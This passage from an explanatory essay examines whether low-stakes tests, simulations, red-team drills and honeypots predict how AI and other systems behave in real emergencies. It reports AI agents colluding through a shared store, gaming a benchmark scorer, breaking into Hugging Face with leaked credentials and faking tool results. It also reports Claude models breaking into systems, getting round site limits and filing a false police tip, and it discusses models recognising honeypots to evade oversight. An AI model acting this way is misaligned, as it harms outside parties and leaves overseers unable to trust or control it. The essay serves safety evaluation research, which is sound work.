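which is almost exactly its actual score. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39%, only half of what the researchers observed, so repetition can't be the whole story there. Claude Sonnet 4 would have reached 38% but stayed at 12.2%, probably because it kept resisting in most of the scenarios where it had resisted at first.

Sehwag and colleagues report that over 90% of GPT-4o's harmful choices came immediately after a pressure message. This doesn't by itself show that the pressure worked, because GPT-4o gave up in about half of the rounds, and each time the next message it received was another pressure message. A comparison with 12 neutral reminders would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being asked again.

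Two other features of the benchmark limit what its scores show about emergencies. The urgency exists only in the wording of the messages, because a model has the same 12 turns whether its deadline is an hour or six months away. The benchmark also treats giving up as the safe choice, so a model could get a perfect score by abandoning every difficult task, even though giving up is often unsafe in an emergency.

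The failures are still informative, because these models broke an explicit rule after reading what would happen if they did. Following rules in routine work doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them when its work is going badly. However, the individual scores are for models from 2024 and 2025 and can't be applied to their successors. More capable models still need testing, because ability had almost no relation to misconduct across the 12 models.

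### Medical emergencies on paper

A medical test varied the severity of the situation instead of the pressure. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on health, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine, each under 16 conditions, and collected 960 answers for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, calls this the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

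Three doctors had independently sorted the cases into non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent and emergency. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that ChatGPT Health did well on the semi-urgent and urgent cases but badly on the non-urgent cases and emergencies. It recommended more urgent care than needed in 65% of the non-urgent cases and less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies. For example, it advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

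The errors on the most and least urgent cases go in opposite directions, so making the tool more cautious in every case would not fix both. They also cast some doubt on the good results for the cases in between, because a tool that told everybody to see a doctor in a day or two would get many of those right without assessing any of them.

Ashwin Ramaswamy, the lead researcher, explains in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* that ChatGPT Health performed well on textbook emergencies, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but struggled when the danger was less obvious. The 747 pilots similarly knew what to do about a stall but did much worse when it came in an unfamiliar form. A test with only strokes and allergic reactions might have given ChatGPT Health an excellent score for emergencies.

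The 52% figure is less precise than one might expect from 960 answers. If a quarter of the cases were emergencies, there would be 15 of them, each appearing 16 times. If the tool always got eight of those wrong, the rate would be 53%, and a different set of 15 emergencies might produce a very different rate. The test shows that the tool can miss serious emergencies, but not how often this happens among the people who use it.

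Written cases also leave out much of what happens when someone falls ill. A frightened person may forget to mention the most important symptom, making it harder for the tool to give the right advice. Or the person may get worse and write again an hour later, giving the tool another chance to get it right. A relative may ignore the advice and call an ambulance. Some of these would raise the real rate of harm and others would lower it, and written cases can't show which effect is larger.

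Hospitals could test the tool on real cases by collecting the descriptions patients give when they first ask for help, obtaining the tool's advice on each without acting on it, and comparing that advice with the eventual diagnosis. A large hospital sees many medical emergencies every week, even though any one person rarely has one.

### Checking a simulator against reality

The same procedure works for any simulation of events that people can also observe or safely stage. Engineers choose a set of situations and record what the simulator predicts for each. Then they run the real versions and compare the results. The predictions have to come first because anyone who knows the real results can adjust the simulator until it reproduces them, which is little evidence that it can predict the next case.

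Suppose the makers of a driverless car simulate 100 difficult situations and predict collisions in 20 of them. They then stage all 100 on a test track with soft dummies. The car hits the dummy in 12 of the 20 situations where they predicted a collision, and in four of the 80 where they predicted none. The predictions were correct in 88 situations, but predicting "no collision" every time would have been correct in 84.

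This simulator is useful for finding faults, because more than half of the situations it flagged led to real collisions, compared with 16 in 100 situations picked at random from the set. For certification, the four missed collisions matter most. They were a quarter of all the real collisions, and the car would have passed the simulated test in every one of them. Even if all 80 predictions of safety had been correct, they would only support a miss rate below about 4%, at 95% confidence.

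Studies of automated driving have made parts of this comparison. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study that tested a car following another car, and a stand-in pedestrian crossing the road, in pure simulation, on real roads and in a mixture of the two. The results differed measurably between the methods. Real tests were the most realistic but also the most expensive and the hardest to control, with the mixture in between. In other work that the survey covers, researchers used simulation to find critical situations and then recreated them in the real world. This is probably the best use of an imperfect simulator, because a false alarm wastes only an afternoon at the track. But it won't catch the situations that the simulator wrongly passes, unless the researchers also recreate some of the situations it passed.

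Staging real crashes is expensive, so engineers often check the components of a simulation separately. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) discusses two of these indirect checks. One compares how well the car recognises objects in computer-generated scenes and in natural ones. The other tests whether steering and braking have the same effect in the simulator as on the road. Good results on both should increase confidence in the simulation, but neither check covers other drivers, who may react to a sudden swerve in ways that their simulated counterparts don't.

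Tests of car sensors in artificial rain raise the same difficulty. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) distinguishes two ways of checking artificial rain against real rain. In a direct check, engineers measure how closely the two match, for instance in the size of the drops. In an indirect check, they see whether the system behaves the same way in both, such as by failing to spot the same pedestrians. An indirect check is closer to what a safety assessor wants to know, but its result applies only to the system tested. A direct check applies to any system, but the engineers have to guess which properties of rain matter to a camera.

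A simulator can also be accurate in everyday driving and wrong in emergencies. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems (2023)* describes a tool that creates risky situations that random simulation would rarely produce. The tool exposed flaws in the simulated cars' driving and in the simulator itself. A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) could stop in less than 3.5 metres, which is impossible in reality.

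To stop in 3.5 metres, the simulated car must decelerate at v²/2d, or about 14 metres per second squared, nearly one and a half times the acceleration of gravity. A real car with excellent brakes and tyres on a dry road manages roughly 10, so it needs about five metres. If a child steps out four metres ahead, the simulated car stops in time and the real one hits the child at around 16 km/h. Gentle braking at a red light could look the same in both, so millions of simulated kilometres of normal traffic might never reveal the error.

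A simulator's accuracy is checked with particular driving software and may not carry over to other software. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that proving a simulator faithful is as hard as proving the car safe. Suppose the simulated accident rate for one version of the software matches the real one to within one in a billion. Engineers then update the software, and the new version does something the old one never did, such as creeping forward at junctions to claim a gap. If the simulator does not model how people respond to this, its accident rate for the new version may be badly wrong.

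The argument is a good reason not to certify new software on an old validation, but it doesn't make validation pointless. An update that changes only the colours on the passengers' screen is no reason to distrust the simulator. The more differently a new version behaves from the old one, the more of the comparison engineers need to repeat. Following this rule takes a lot of work for language models, because a new model may try actions that the designers of a simulated office or network never programmed a response to.

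### When there is no real event to compare

Car crashes and medical emergencies happen every day, so researchers can check simulations of them against real cases. Nuclear crises are too rare and too dangerous for that. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) places frontier language models in simulated nuclear crises and records their choices. Earlier researchers had no data on what AI systems themselves would decide. They had mostly reasoned from theory, for example about whether AI would leave leaders less time to decide, or had surveyed people about automated weapons.

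Simulation is the only safe way to get data on how an AI system behaves in a nuclear crisis. Designers can reproduce the messages between governments, the shrinking time to respond and an opponent who may be bluffing. They can also change one of these factors at a time to see whether the model becomes more aggressive, which is impossible in a real crisis. But no AI system has commanded one side of a real nuclear crisis, so nobody can calculate how often simulations give false alarms or miss disasters.

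Failing a simulated emergency should therefore count for much more than passing one. If a model launches nuclear weapons in a simulated crisis, military planners have good reason to keep it away from such decisions, even if they doubt it would do the same in a real one. If it avoids escalation in a thousand simulated crises, that shows only how it behaves when no city is at risk, and it may have detected that the crises were simulated.

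## What red-team drills and honeypots can show

A simulated emergency contains only the problems its designers thought of. In a red-team drill, people or programs instead look for any condition that makes the system fail. A honeypot is a trap in which testers give the system an apparent chance to do something seriously wrong, such as use an unguarded password to the company's bank account, and see whether it does.

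### Why searching beats sampling

Suppose a machine has five dials with ten settings each, and it fails at only one of the 100,000 combinations. A tester who tries combinations at random needs 100,000 tries on average. But suppose the machine also runs a little slower for each dial that is on its bad setting. A tester who notices this can work on one dial at a time and find the failure in at most 50 tries.

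Red teams get much of their speed from signs like this. They can use a near miss to decide where to look next, and after one failure they can try variations on it. They can also skip the routine cases that make up most of the operational profile. Ladkin's assessors did this when they switched on a GPS jammer and soon exposed a dependence that the software's developer had denied.

If a hidden behaviour appears only when several conditions are all met, and meeting some of them gives no sign, searching for it works little better than random guessing. Cryptographic backdoors resist searches for this reason. A system that behaved well until it was sure an emergency was real might give a red team just as few clues.

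### A filter that should never miss an injury

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tried to use this kind of search to make AI systems more reliable. They wanted methods for building systems that avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use, and they practised on a harmless substitute, injuries in fiction. A language model wrote continuations of short stories, and a second model, the classifier, rejected any in which somebody got hurt. Like many real catastrophes, a fictional injury is hard to define by a formal rule.

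Without the classifier, about 2.4% of the continuations contained an injury. With the classifier on a very strict setting, about 0.003% did, or roughly one in 33,000. Contractors using a software tool to write passages that would fool the classifier took 13 minutes on average to produce one that worked. Each failure cost about $8 to find, which the team estimated was about 1,000 times cheaper than random sampling.

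A reader objected that this comparison gave the tool credit for the contractors' own ingenuity. The team agreed and ran a direct comparison, in which the tool only about doubled the contractors' speed. Most of the advantage in the first comparison came from having people search.

In the next stage, called adversarial training, the team trained the classifier on the contractors' successful attacks and on automatic paraphrases, then had the contractors attack the new version. After several rounds, the contractors took 26 minutes to find each failure instead of 13. The failure rate on ordinary passages hardly changed.

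So the classifier had become harder to fool on purpose without becoming noticeably safer in everyday use. This is possible because the two measurements cover different inputs. Ziegler and colleagues had written that success required the attacks to cover enough of the inputs that could lead to catastrophe. Nobody could check whether the attacks did, because that would have required a list of the failures the attackers had missed.

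Later in 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reported that the project had fallen well short of its original aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as the team could tell. Failures still turned up in random samples, and some of those that searchers found were blatant. The team also added a note to its first announcement calling the tone too positive. It didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work, since better training choices might have given a better result.

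### What an empty search measures

If contractors find failures at a steady rate, with an average of T minutes between them, the chance that a search of t minutes finds nothing is

e^(−t/T)

An hour's search finds nothing about 1% of the time with the original classifier (T = 13) and about 10% of the time with the retrained one (T = 26). A ten-minute search finds nothing 46% and 68% of the time, respectively, so its result hardly helps distinguish the two. A red team that reports finding nothing gives the reader very little information unless it also reports how long it searched, with what tools and with what skill.

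Even when a red team searches for a long time and finds no failures, the result only shows that these people, looking for this kind of failure, would probably take a long time to find one. Someone with a better idea may find one quickly.

Public competitions show how many failures a large crowd can find. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts, across 44 realistic settings, to get 22 AI agents to break their operators' rules, for example by giving out private data. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. When the researchers replayed a selection of the strongest attempts against 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

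If an attack succeeds on average once in 30 independent attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 71% chance of finding nothing, and one who makes 100 has a 3% chance. A small team could easily approve an agent that a much larger group would quickly get to fail.

The one-in-30 figure depends on who entered the competition and how hard they tried, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary users or for emergencies. Red teams look for weak points deliberately, so many of the failures they find would never come up by accident in a flood. But a flood can create conditions that no red team could arrange, such as a whole city losing power. A failure that a red team finds is solid evidence, because anyone can run the same input again and watch the system fail. Finding no failures doesn't give a probability of failure on demand, because the red team didn't draw its cases from the operational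 profile.

### How much twenty refused baits prove

Honeypots seem better suited to certification, because testers can count them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. A dangerous system takes each bait with probability 0.3, a safe one never does, and each honeypot is independent of the others. After the system has passed n honeypots, the chance that it is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.7ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.9)

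A dangerous system would have about one chance in 1,250 of passing 20 tests in a row. Twenty passes therefore cut the probability that the system is dangerous from 10% to about 0.009%, which looks like a very good result for one afternoon of testing.

Now suppose there is an even chance that a dangerous system recognises every honeypot and leaves them all alone. Its chance of passing all n becomes

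0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ

and the same 20 passes leave a 5.3% chance that the system is dangerous.

| Honeypots passed | Chance of danger if the system recognises none | Chance of danger if there is an even chance that it recognises all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 0.009% | 5.3% |
| 100 | practically zero | 5.3% |

The figures in the last column stop falling almost at once, because nearly all the remaining dangerous systems recognise every honeypot. The assumption that some systems can do this is hard to dismiss, because Google DeepMind found that Gemini avoided misconduct when it reasoned that a situation was a trap.

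Making honeypots more realistic helps much more than adding more of them. If greater realism cuts the chance that a dangerous system recognises them from 50% to 10%, a system that passes 20 honeypots has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. To get that below 0.1%, testers would have to be about 99% sure that a dangerous system couldn't recognise the honeypots. If they were less sure, no number of passes would be enough.

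Varying the honeypots also helps. Suppose testers use 20 different honeypots, and a dangerous system has an even chance of recognising each one, independently of the others. It passes any one of them with probability 0.85 and all 20 with probability 0.039, so a clean record leaves a 0.4% chance that the system is dangerous. With five types of honeypot and four examples of each, that chance is 1.0%. The number of tests is the same in every case.

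Honeypots that look different can still share a giveaway. One might offer a password, another an unlocked bank account, and a third a server that nobody seems to be watching. If the activity logs in all three begin on the morning of the test, a system that checks the logs will recognise every one, so they count as one type of honeypot in the calculation.

The other assumptions matter too. A dangerous system might take only one bait in 100 because it is waiting for a better opportunity, such as a real emergency in which all the staff are busy. Twenty passes would then lower the estimated chance that the system is dangerous only from 10% to 8.3%. The starting figure is also a judgement, made without evidence from the honeypots. If there were an even chance that the system could recognise the honeypots, an assessor who began at 50% would still be at 33% after 20 passes.

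A taken bait is more informative, but it doesn't prove that a system is dangerous if safe systems sometimes take one by mistake, for instance because they treat the situation as a puzzle. If a safe system did so once in 50 honeypots, a single taken bait would raise the chance that the system is dangerous from 10% to about 63%. That is ample reason to keep the system away from anything important while somebody finds out why it took the bait.

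### Whether a model believes the bait

So testers need to know how often models recognise honeypots. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from early 2025, was a first step towards building better honeypots. The researchers collected 198 chats and agent tasks, some real and some from tests, and used 162 different questions to ask three models of the time whether each looked real.

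In chats, the models again took multiple-choice options as a sign of a test, while spelling mistakes made a chat look real. In agent tasks, they became suspicious of simplified tools and placeholder file names such as "foo/bar.py". A user who changed the requirements halfway through made a task more convincing. Testers can fairly easily avoid the signs of a test and imitate the signs of real use.

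Another cue, the presence of an ethical question, is harder to remove because every honeypot has to offer the system a chance to do something wrong. Scenarios that raised an ethical question looked less real to the models in both chats and agent tasks.

Testers can hide the bait among records of real work. Ivanov reports building tests for scheming (when a model secretly pursues its own goals) that models couldn't distinguish from data from real use. This is probably the right direction, but a dangerous model might recognise a honeypot and still say it looked real, so a tester who relies on the model's answers could miss it.

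Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity for signs that they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

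The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how those choices changed. The criticism is fair, because a pass is worthless if the model turned down bait it would otherwise have taken.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured such a difference at OpenAI in long tasks where an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look worse than they were.

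Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling the agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's actual purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling them a wrong purpose shifted the results in the other. As with Gemini and Qwen, what a model thought the test was for seemed to matter most. A honeypot's purpose is often easy to guess, so the gap may not run in the same reassuring direction in honeypots as it did in these tests.

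### When a drill stops being low-stakes

Testers could make a drill perfectly realistic by giving the system real control in a real emergency. To show with 99% confidence that the system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies, they would need about 4,600 of them without a failure. Over that many emergencies, a system that failed at exactly that rate would cause an average of 4.6 of the disasters that certification is meant to prevent.

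Every practical drill therefore leaves out something real, usually by sealing the system off from the world. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one particular weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but hundreds of them worked together and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

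METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how this happened. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

The trouble began because a fault in the benchmark gave many agents an impossible task. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents eventually left messages there.

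Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these for full marks, because OpenAI hadn't switched on any check of how they got them. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a scorer would check, so they spent days trying to fool it. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer, and about 700 took part before Hugging Face shut the last of them out on 13 July. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task.

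This is better evidence of what the agents would do to real people than any sealed drill could have provided. It also shows why testing one agent at a time can mislead. No agent had to find the credentials, invent the attack and carry it out alone. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began to spread, over 90% quickly joined in. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research model, so whatever made one copy willing to help was probably present in nearly all of them.

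OpenAI had received a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the software store. It paused some of its tests and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages that earlier agents had left there. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day new agents were exchanging messages by a different route. The staff had repaired the weakness they knew about, much as Ziegler and colleagues had retrained their classifier on the failures their contractors found.

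The agents also interfered with the record of the test. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that an agent had faked. The fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, but it can't rule out subtler ones, and a clean transcript isn't good evidence if the system under test could have altered it. The three people reviewing the transcripts couldn't read everything, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

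None of this shows how often products misbehave in everyday use. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, and it had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards for the test. METR thinks those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Anthropic's tests had also reached real companies when a configuration error left Claude online. Fortune (2026) reports that one model took the real network for a simulation partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. A harmful software package it published ended up on 15 real systems. Another model scanned about 9,000 targets and had already broken into one company's application when it concluded that the company wasn't part of the exercise and stopped. A sealed simulation could not have shown the model stopping for that reason, because it would have contained no outside company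 to recognise.

### Cutting the connection

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported a further group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and found little real-world effect.

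In one test, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The tip had landed in spam, but for more than eleven weeks nobody at the police department knew that a test had produced it.

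*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. The decision is easy to defend, since the police had not agreed to take part in a test, but it also makes the evaluations somewhat less realistic.

Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably have filled in a copy of the police form as readily as the real one, so an offline test could catch that kind of carelessness without risk to anyone. Such a test reveals less about a model that checks whether its surroundings are real before it acts.

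Testers can keep a test more realistic by stopping a harmful action at the last moment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape from a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits honeypots well because testers want to know about the attempt and don't need it to succeed.

A test that ends at the first mistake works less well for emergencies. Suppose a system running a chemical plant opens the wrong valve during a fire. The outcome may depend on whether the system detects the rising pressure and closes the valve again, which the test would not measure.

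## What standby generators did in tests and in real power losses

Nuclear power plants keep large diesel generators that run only in tests and when the plant loses outside power. The plants record how the generators perform in both cases, so anyone can check whether the tests predicted how they performed in real power losses.

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so pumps have to keep cooling it. The pumps normally draw electricity from the grid, but American rules also require every plant to have its own supply that can do the job even if one part fails. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* (2025) counts 234 emergency diesel generators at 94 plants.

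### How the generators work

When the voltage drops on the line that feeds the safety equipment, compressed air turns the diesel engine over until it fires. The engine drives a generator, and a circuit breaker connects it to the line. A device called a sequencer then switches on the pumps and other equipment in stages, because the engine might stall if it took the whole load at once. Most plants allow about ten seconds for the start. The generator then has to run until outside power returns, which may take hours.

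Operators start each generator about once a month and usually run it for an hour or so. About every 18 months they do a longer set of tests, including an endurance run that traditionally lasts 24 hours.

In *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, Idaho National Laboratory's review of American generators, Ma (2023) counts an unplanned start as a real demand only if the line had actually lost voltage. The generator then had to start, take up the load and carry it until normal power came back. Ma leaves out starts triggered by a false signal while the line still has power, because the generator has nothing to carry.

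Standby generators rarely face a real demand to start. Ma counts 597 such demands between 2003 and 2022, about one per generator every eight years. Over the same period, the generators started about 82,000 times in all, mostly in tests.

### Failures from 1987 to 1993

Idaho National Laboratory's earlier *Emergency Diesel Generator Executive Summary*, which covers seven years of operation, reports 50 failures in 181 unplanned demands and 682 of the 18-month tests. From these, it estimated a 4.4% probability that a generator would fail to do its job in an eight-hour emergency.

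Dividing 50 by 863 gives a higher figure, 5.8%. The study instead estimated the chance of each kind of failure separately and combined them. It left out maintenance done while the reactor was shut down, and it gave credit for failures that staff fixed during a real demand. Without that credit, the estimate rises to 6.9%.

About 70% of the 0.044 came from generators that were out of service for maintenance when the plant needed them. Ordinary tests miss these failures because nobody schedules a test for a generator that is under maintenance, whereas a power loss can come on any day. The analysis behind the regulator's rule on power losses had assumed that generators would be unavailable because of maintenance 0.7% of the time, but the figure in the records was about 3%.

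The difference decided whether plants met their reliability targets:

| Target for each generator | Plants that met it, ignoring maintenance | Plants that met it, counting maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44 of 44 | 40 of 44 |
| 97.5% | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

Nearly every plant would have seemed to meet its target if judged only by how its generators ran. Once someone notices that this leaves out the time generators are out of service, plants can easily record those hours and add them to the calculation. By the time of Ma's study, the estimated share of time lost to testing and maintenance had fallen to about 1.5%.

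The second finding is that monthly tests could be too short to reveal some faults. When a generator started properly in an 18-month test but stopped later, the cause was usually a leak or a loose part. Mechanics had reassembled something badly, or vibration and wear had weakened it. Many of these faults appeared only after the engine had been running for more than an hour.

The plants' own risk assessments were wrong in the opposite direction about long runs. On average, they put the chance of a generator stopping during a 24-hour emergency about 30 times higher than the study's data supported. Evidence from long runs helped correct both mistakes.

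When the generators were actually needed, they mostly failed for other reasons. Switches that monitor temperature and pressure are supposed to stop an engine before it damages itself, but some tripped intermittently and shut the generator down. In about half of these cases, staff searched for the cause, found nothing, and restarted the generator without repairs. One search took two and a half hours, during which the line to the safety equipment had no power. Other failures came from a faulty timer in a sequencer and an operator's mistake with a running generator.

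An intermittent fault in a switch is hard to catch because the switch may work on the day of the test. Tests also provide little evidence of how fast staff can find a fault during an emergency. Ma had no data on repairs under real emergency conditions, so he used data on ordinary unplanned outages instead. Half of those outages lasted more than about 15 hours.

### How well the tests predicted real performance

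The 1987–1993 study pooled real demands with long tests, so its 0.044 can't show whether the two agree. Ma compares them directly. Risk analysts estimate that a generator fails to start on 0.22% of demands, fails while taking up the load in the first hour on 0.33%, and then fails at a rate of 0.12% per hour. These estimates rest mostly on tests. Ma used them to predict how many failures there should have been in real demands from 2003 to 2022:

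| Stage | Real demands | Failures predicted | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 597 starts | 1.3 | 0 |
| Taking up the load in the first hour | 347 occasions | 1.1 | 1 |
| Running after the first hour | 5,346 hours | 6.3 | 4 |

To check whether chance could explain the differences, Ma simulated the record 1,000 times, each time drawing a failure rate from the estimated range. The chance of at least one failure in taking up the load was 64%, the chance of at least four failures after the first hour was 74%, and the chance of no failures to start was 25%. All three results are therefore consistent with the estimates.

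The tests predicted real performance well, which is the strongest evidence against dismissing low-stakes tests in general. Almost nothing was at stake in more than 95% of the demands used to make the estimates, yet the generators did at least as well in real power losses as estimated.

The rates can be "consistent" and still differ, especially with so few failures. By the formula for failure-free tests, 597 starts without a failure support a failure rate below 0.5% at 95% confidence, a limit more than twice the estimate. The three stages together give a tighter limit, with five failures against 8.7 predicted. If failures are independent, that rules out, at 95% confidence, an overall real failure rate more than about 1.2 times the predicted one.

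The estimates include some real demands, which makes the comparison partly circular, but excluding those demands makes little difference. Ma's yearly counts show 222 failures to start from 2003 to 2022, none of them in the 597 real demands. The other starts, nearly all of them tests, therefore had a failure rate of about 0.27%. At that rate, 597 real demands would produce 1.6 failures on average, and there would be about a 20% chance of no failures.

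More seriously, Ma's comparison leaves out generators that were out of service for testing or maintenance. For an eight-hour emergency, the three failure estimates add up to about 1.4%, and the 1.5% for testing and maintenance brings the total to about 2.9%. So even in the newer data, a generator is slightly more likely to be out of service than to break down. Anyone who quotes the good match between tests and real demands should also quote the 1.5%.

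The match is also between averages for the whole fleet. Two manufacturers supplied only seven of the generators, and those seven had 63 failures between 1998 and 2022, compared with about 21 expected at the industry average rate. An owner of one of these machines would have been wrong to rely on the average. But most of the evidence against them came from tests, so in this case testing worked as intended.

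These comparisons required a shared record of failures at many plants. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General found that the agency's inspectors use such information effectively. It examined 94 minor inspection findings about the generators from March 2019 to May 2024 and saw no steady increase. However, the NRC had not formally evaluated its programme for learning from past failures since 2012, and some staff used informal instruction sheets because the official guidance was out of date.

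More recent data show no sign that the generators are getting worse. *System Study* (Ma, 2025), a companion to the generator study that covers whole emergency power systems, finds no significant trend over the latest ten years in how reliably the systems start, and a significant improvement in how reliably they get through 24 hours. It also notes that a newer edition of the generator study covers the years to 2024.

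Generators are better suited to testing than many AI systems, because a diesel engine can't recognise a test, its task is always the same, and a long test puts much the same load on it as a real power loss. The generators' record therefore supports testing AI components that share these properties, but it can't justify certifying a model that lacks them.

### When all the generators fail together

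A plant can usually withstand the loss of one generator because it has others. The danger is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several machines at once, as when a blackout stalled robotaxis all over San Francisco.

Ma's estimates show how much the number of generators helps. Over 24 hours, the chance that a single generator fails or is out of service comes to about 4.7%. If generators failed independently, the chance of losing two would be 4.7% of 4.7%, and each further generator would cut the risk by another factor of 21. The *System Study* instead models the whole emergency power system, including common causes and the cooling and electrical equipment that the generators depend on:

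| Generators, any one of which is enough | Chance of losing all if they failed independently | Average estimate for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 450 | 1 in 340 |
| Three | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 780 |
| Four or more | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,200 |

Assuming that generators fail independently introduces little error for plants with two generators. For plants with four, it makes a total loss look about 90 times less likely than the model's average estimate. A few high estimates pull that average up, but the median for plants with four or more is still about 1 in 21,000, roughly ten times the risk that independence would imply. These figures are calculated from models because total losses are too rare to count.

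In the worst real case, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid on 11 March 2011. One of its 13 emergency generators was out for maintenance. The other 12 started and supplied the plant for most of an hour, until a tsunami about 14 metres high arrived. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of about six metres.

Seawater flooded the basements where most of the generators stood. Some generators were above the water but were also useless, because the electrical panels connecting them to the plant had flooded. Only one of the 12 could still supply power. The cores of three reactors melted over the following days.

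A table of failures to start would record that afternoon as 12 successes in 12 real demands. Testing each generator more often would not have changed the outcome, because nothing was wrong with them before the water came. The useful evidence was a 2008 calculation by engineers at Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the plant, that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The company asked for further study and did not raise its defences.

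Ma's comparison of tests with real demands includes no disaster of this kind, because no American plant lost its generators to a flood in those twenty years. The good match is therefore evidence only about power losses in which the generators stay dry.

Unlike most of the others, the generator that survived at Fukushima was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building on higher ground. It belonged to Unit 6, workers later ran its power to Unit 5 as well, and neither reactor melted down.

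## How robotaxis and AI weather forecasts have done in real emergencies

The American standby generators had 597 real demands to start in twenty years. Waymo's robotaxis have a much larger record, but nearly all of it is ordinary driving. By June 2026, they had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's own count. They crashed far less often than people do over those miles, but that doesn't establish how they cope with a city-wide power cut or a street full of fire engines.

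### The average record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same places and on the same kinds of road. The robotaxis had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, caused serious injuries or set off airbags. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where the robotaxis had 96% fewer crashes with injuries (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

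An outside group reached a similar result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Their main difficulty was that people and companies report different things. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies had to report a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 robotaxi crashes and asked of each whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes, in about 50 million miles:

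| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Running into the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
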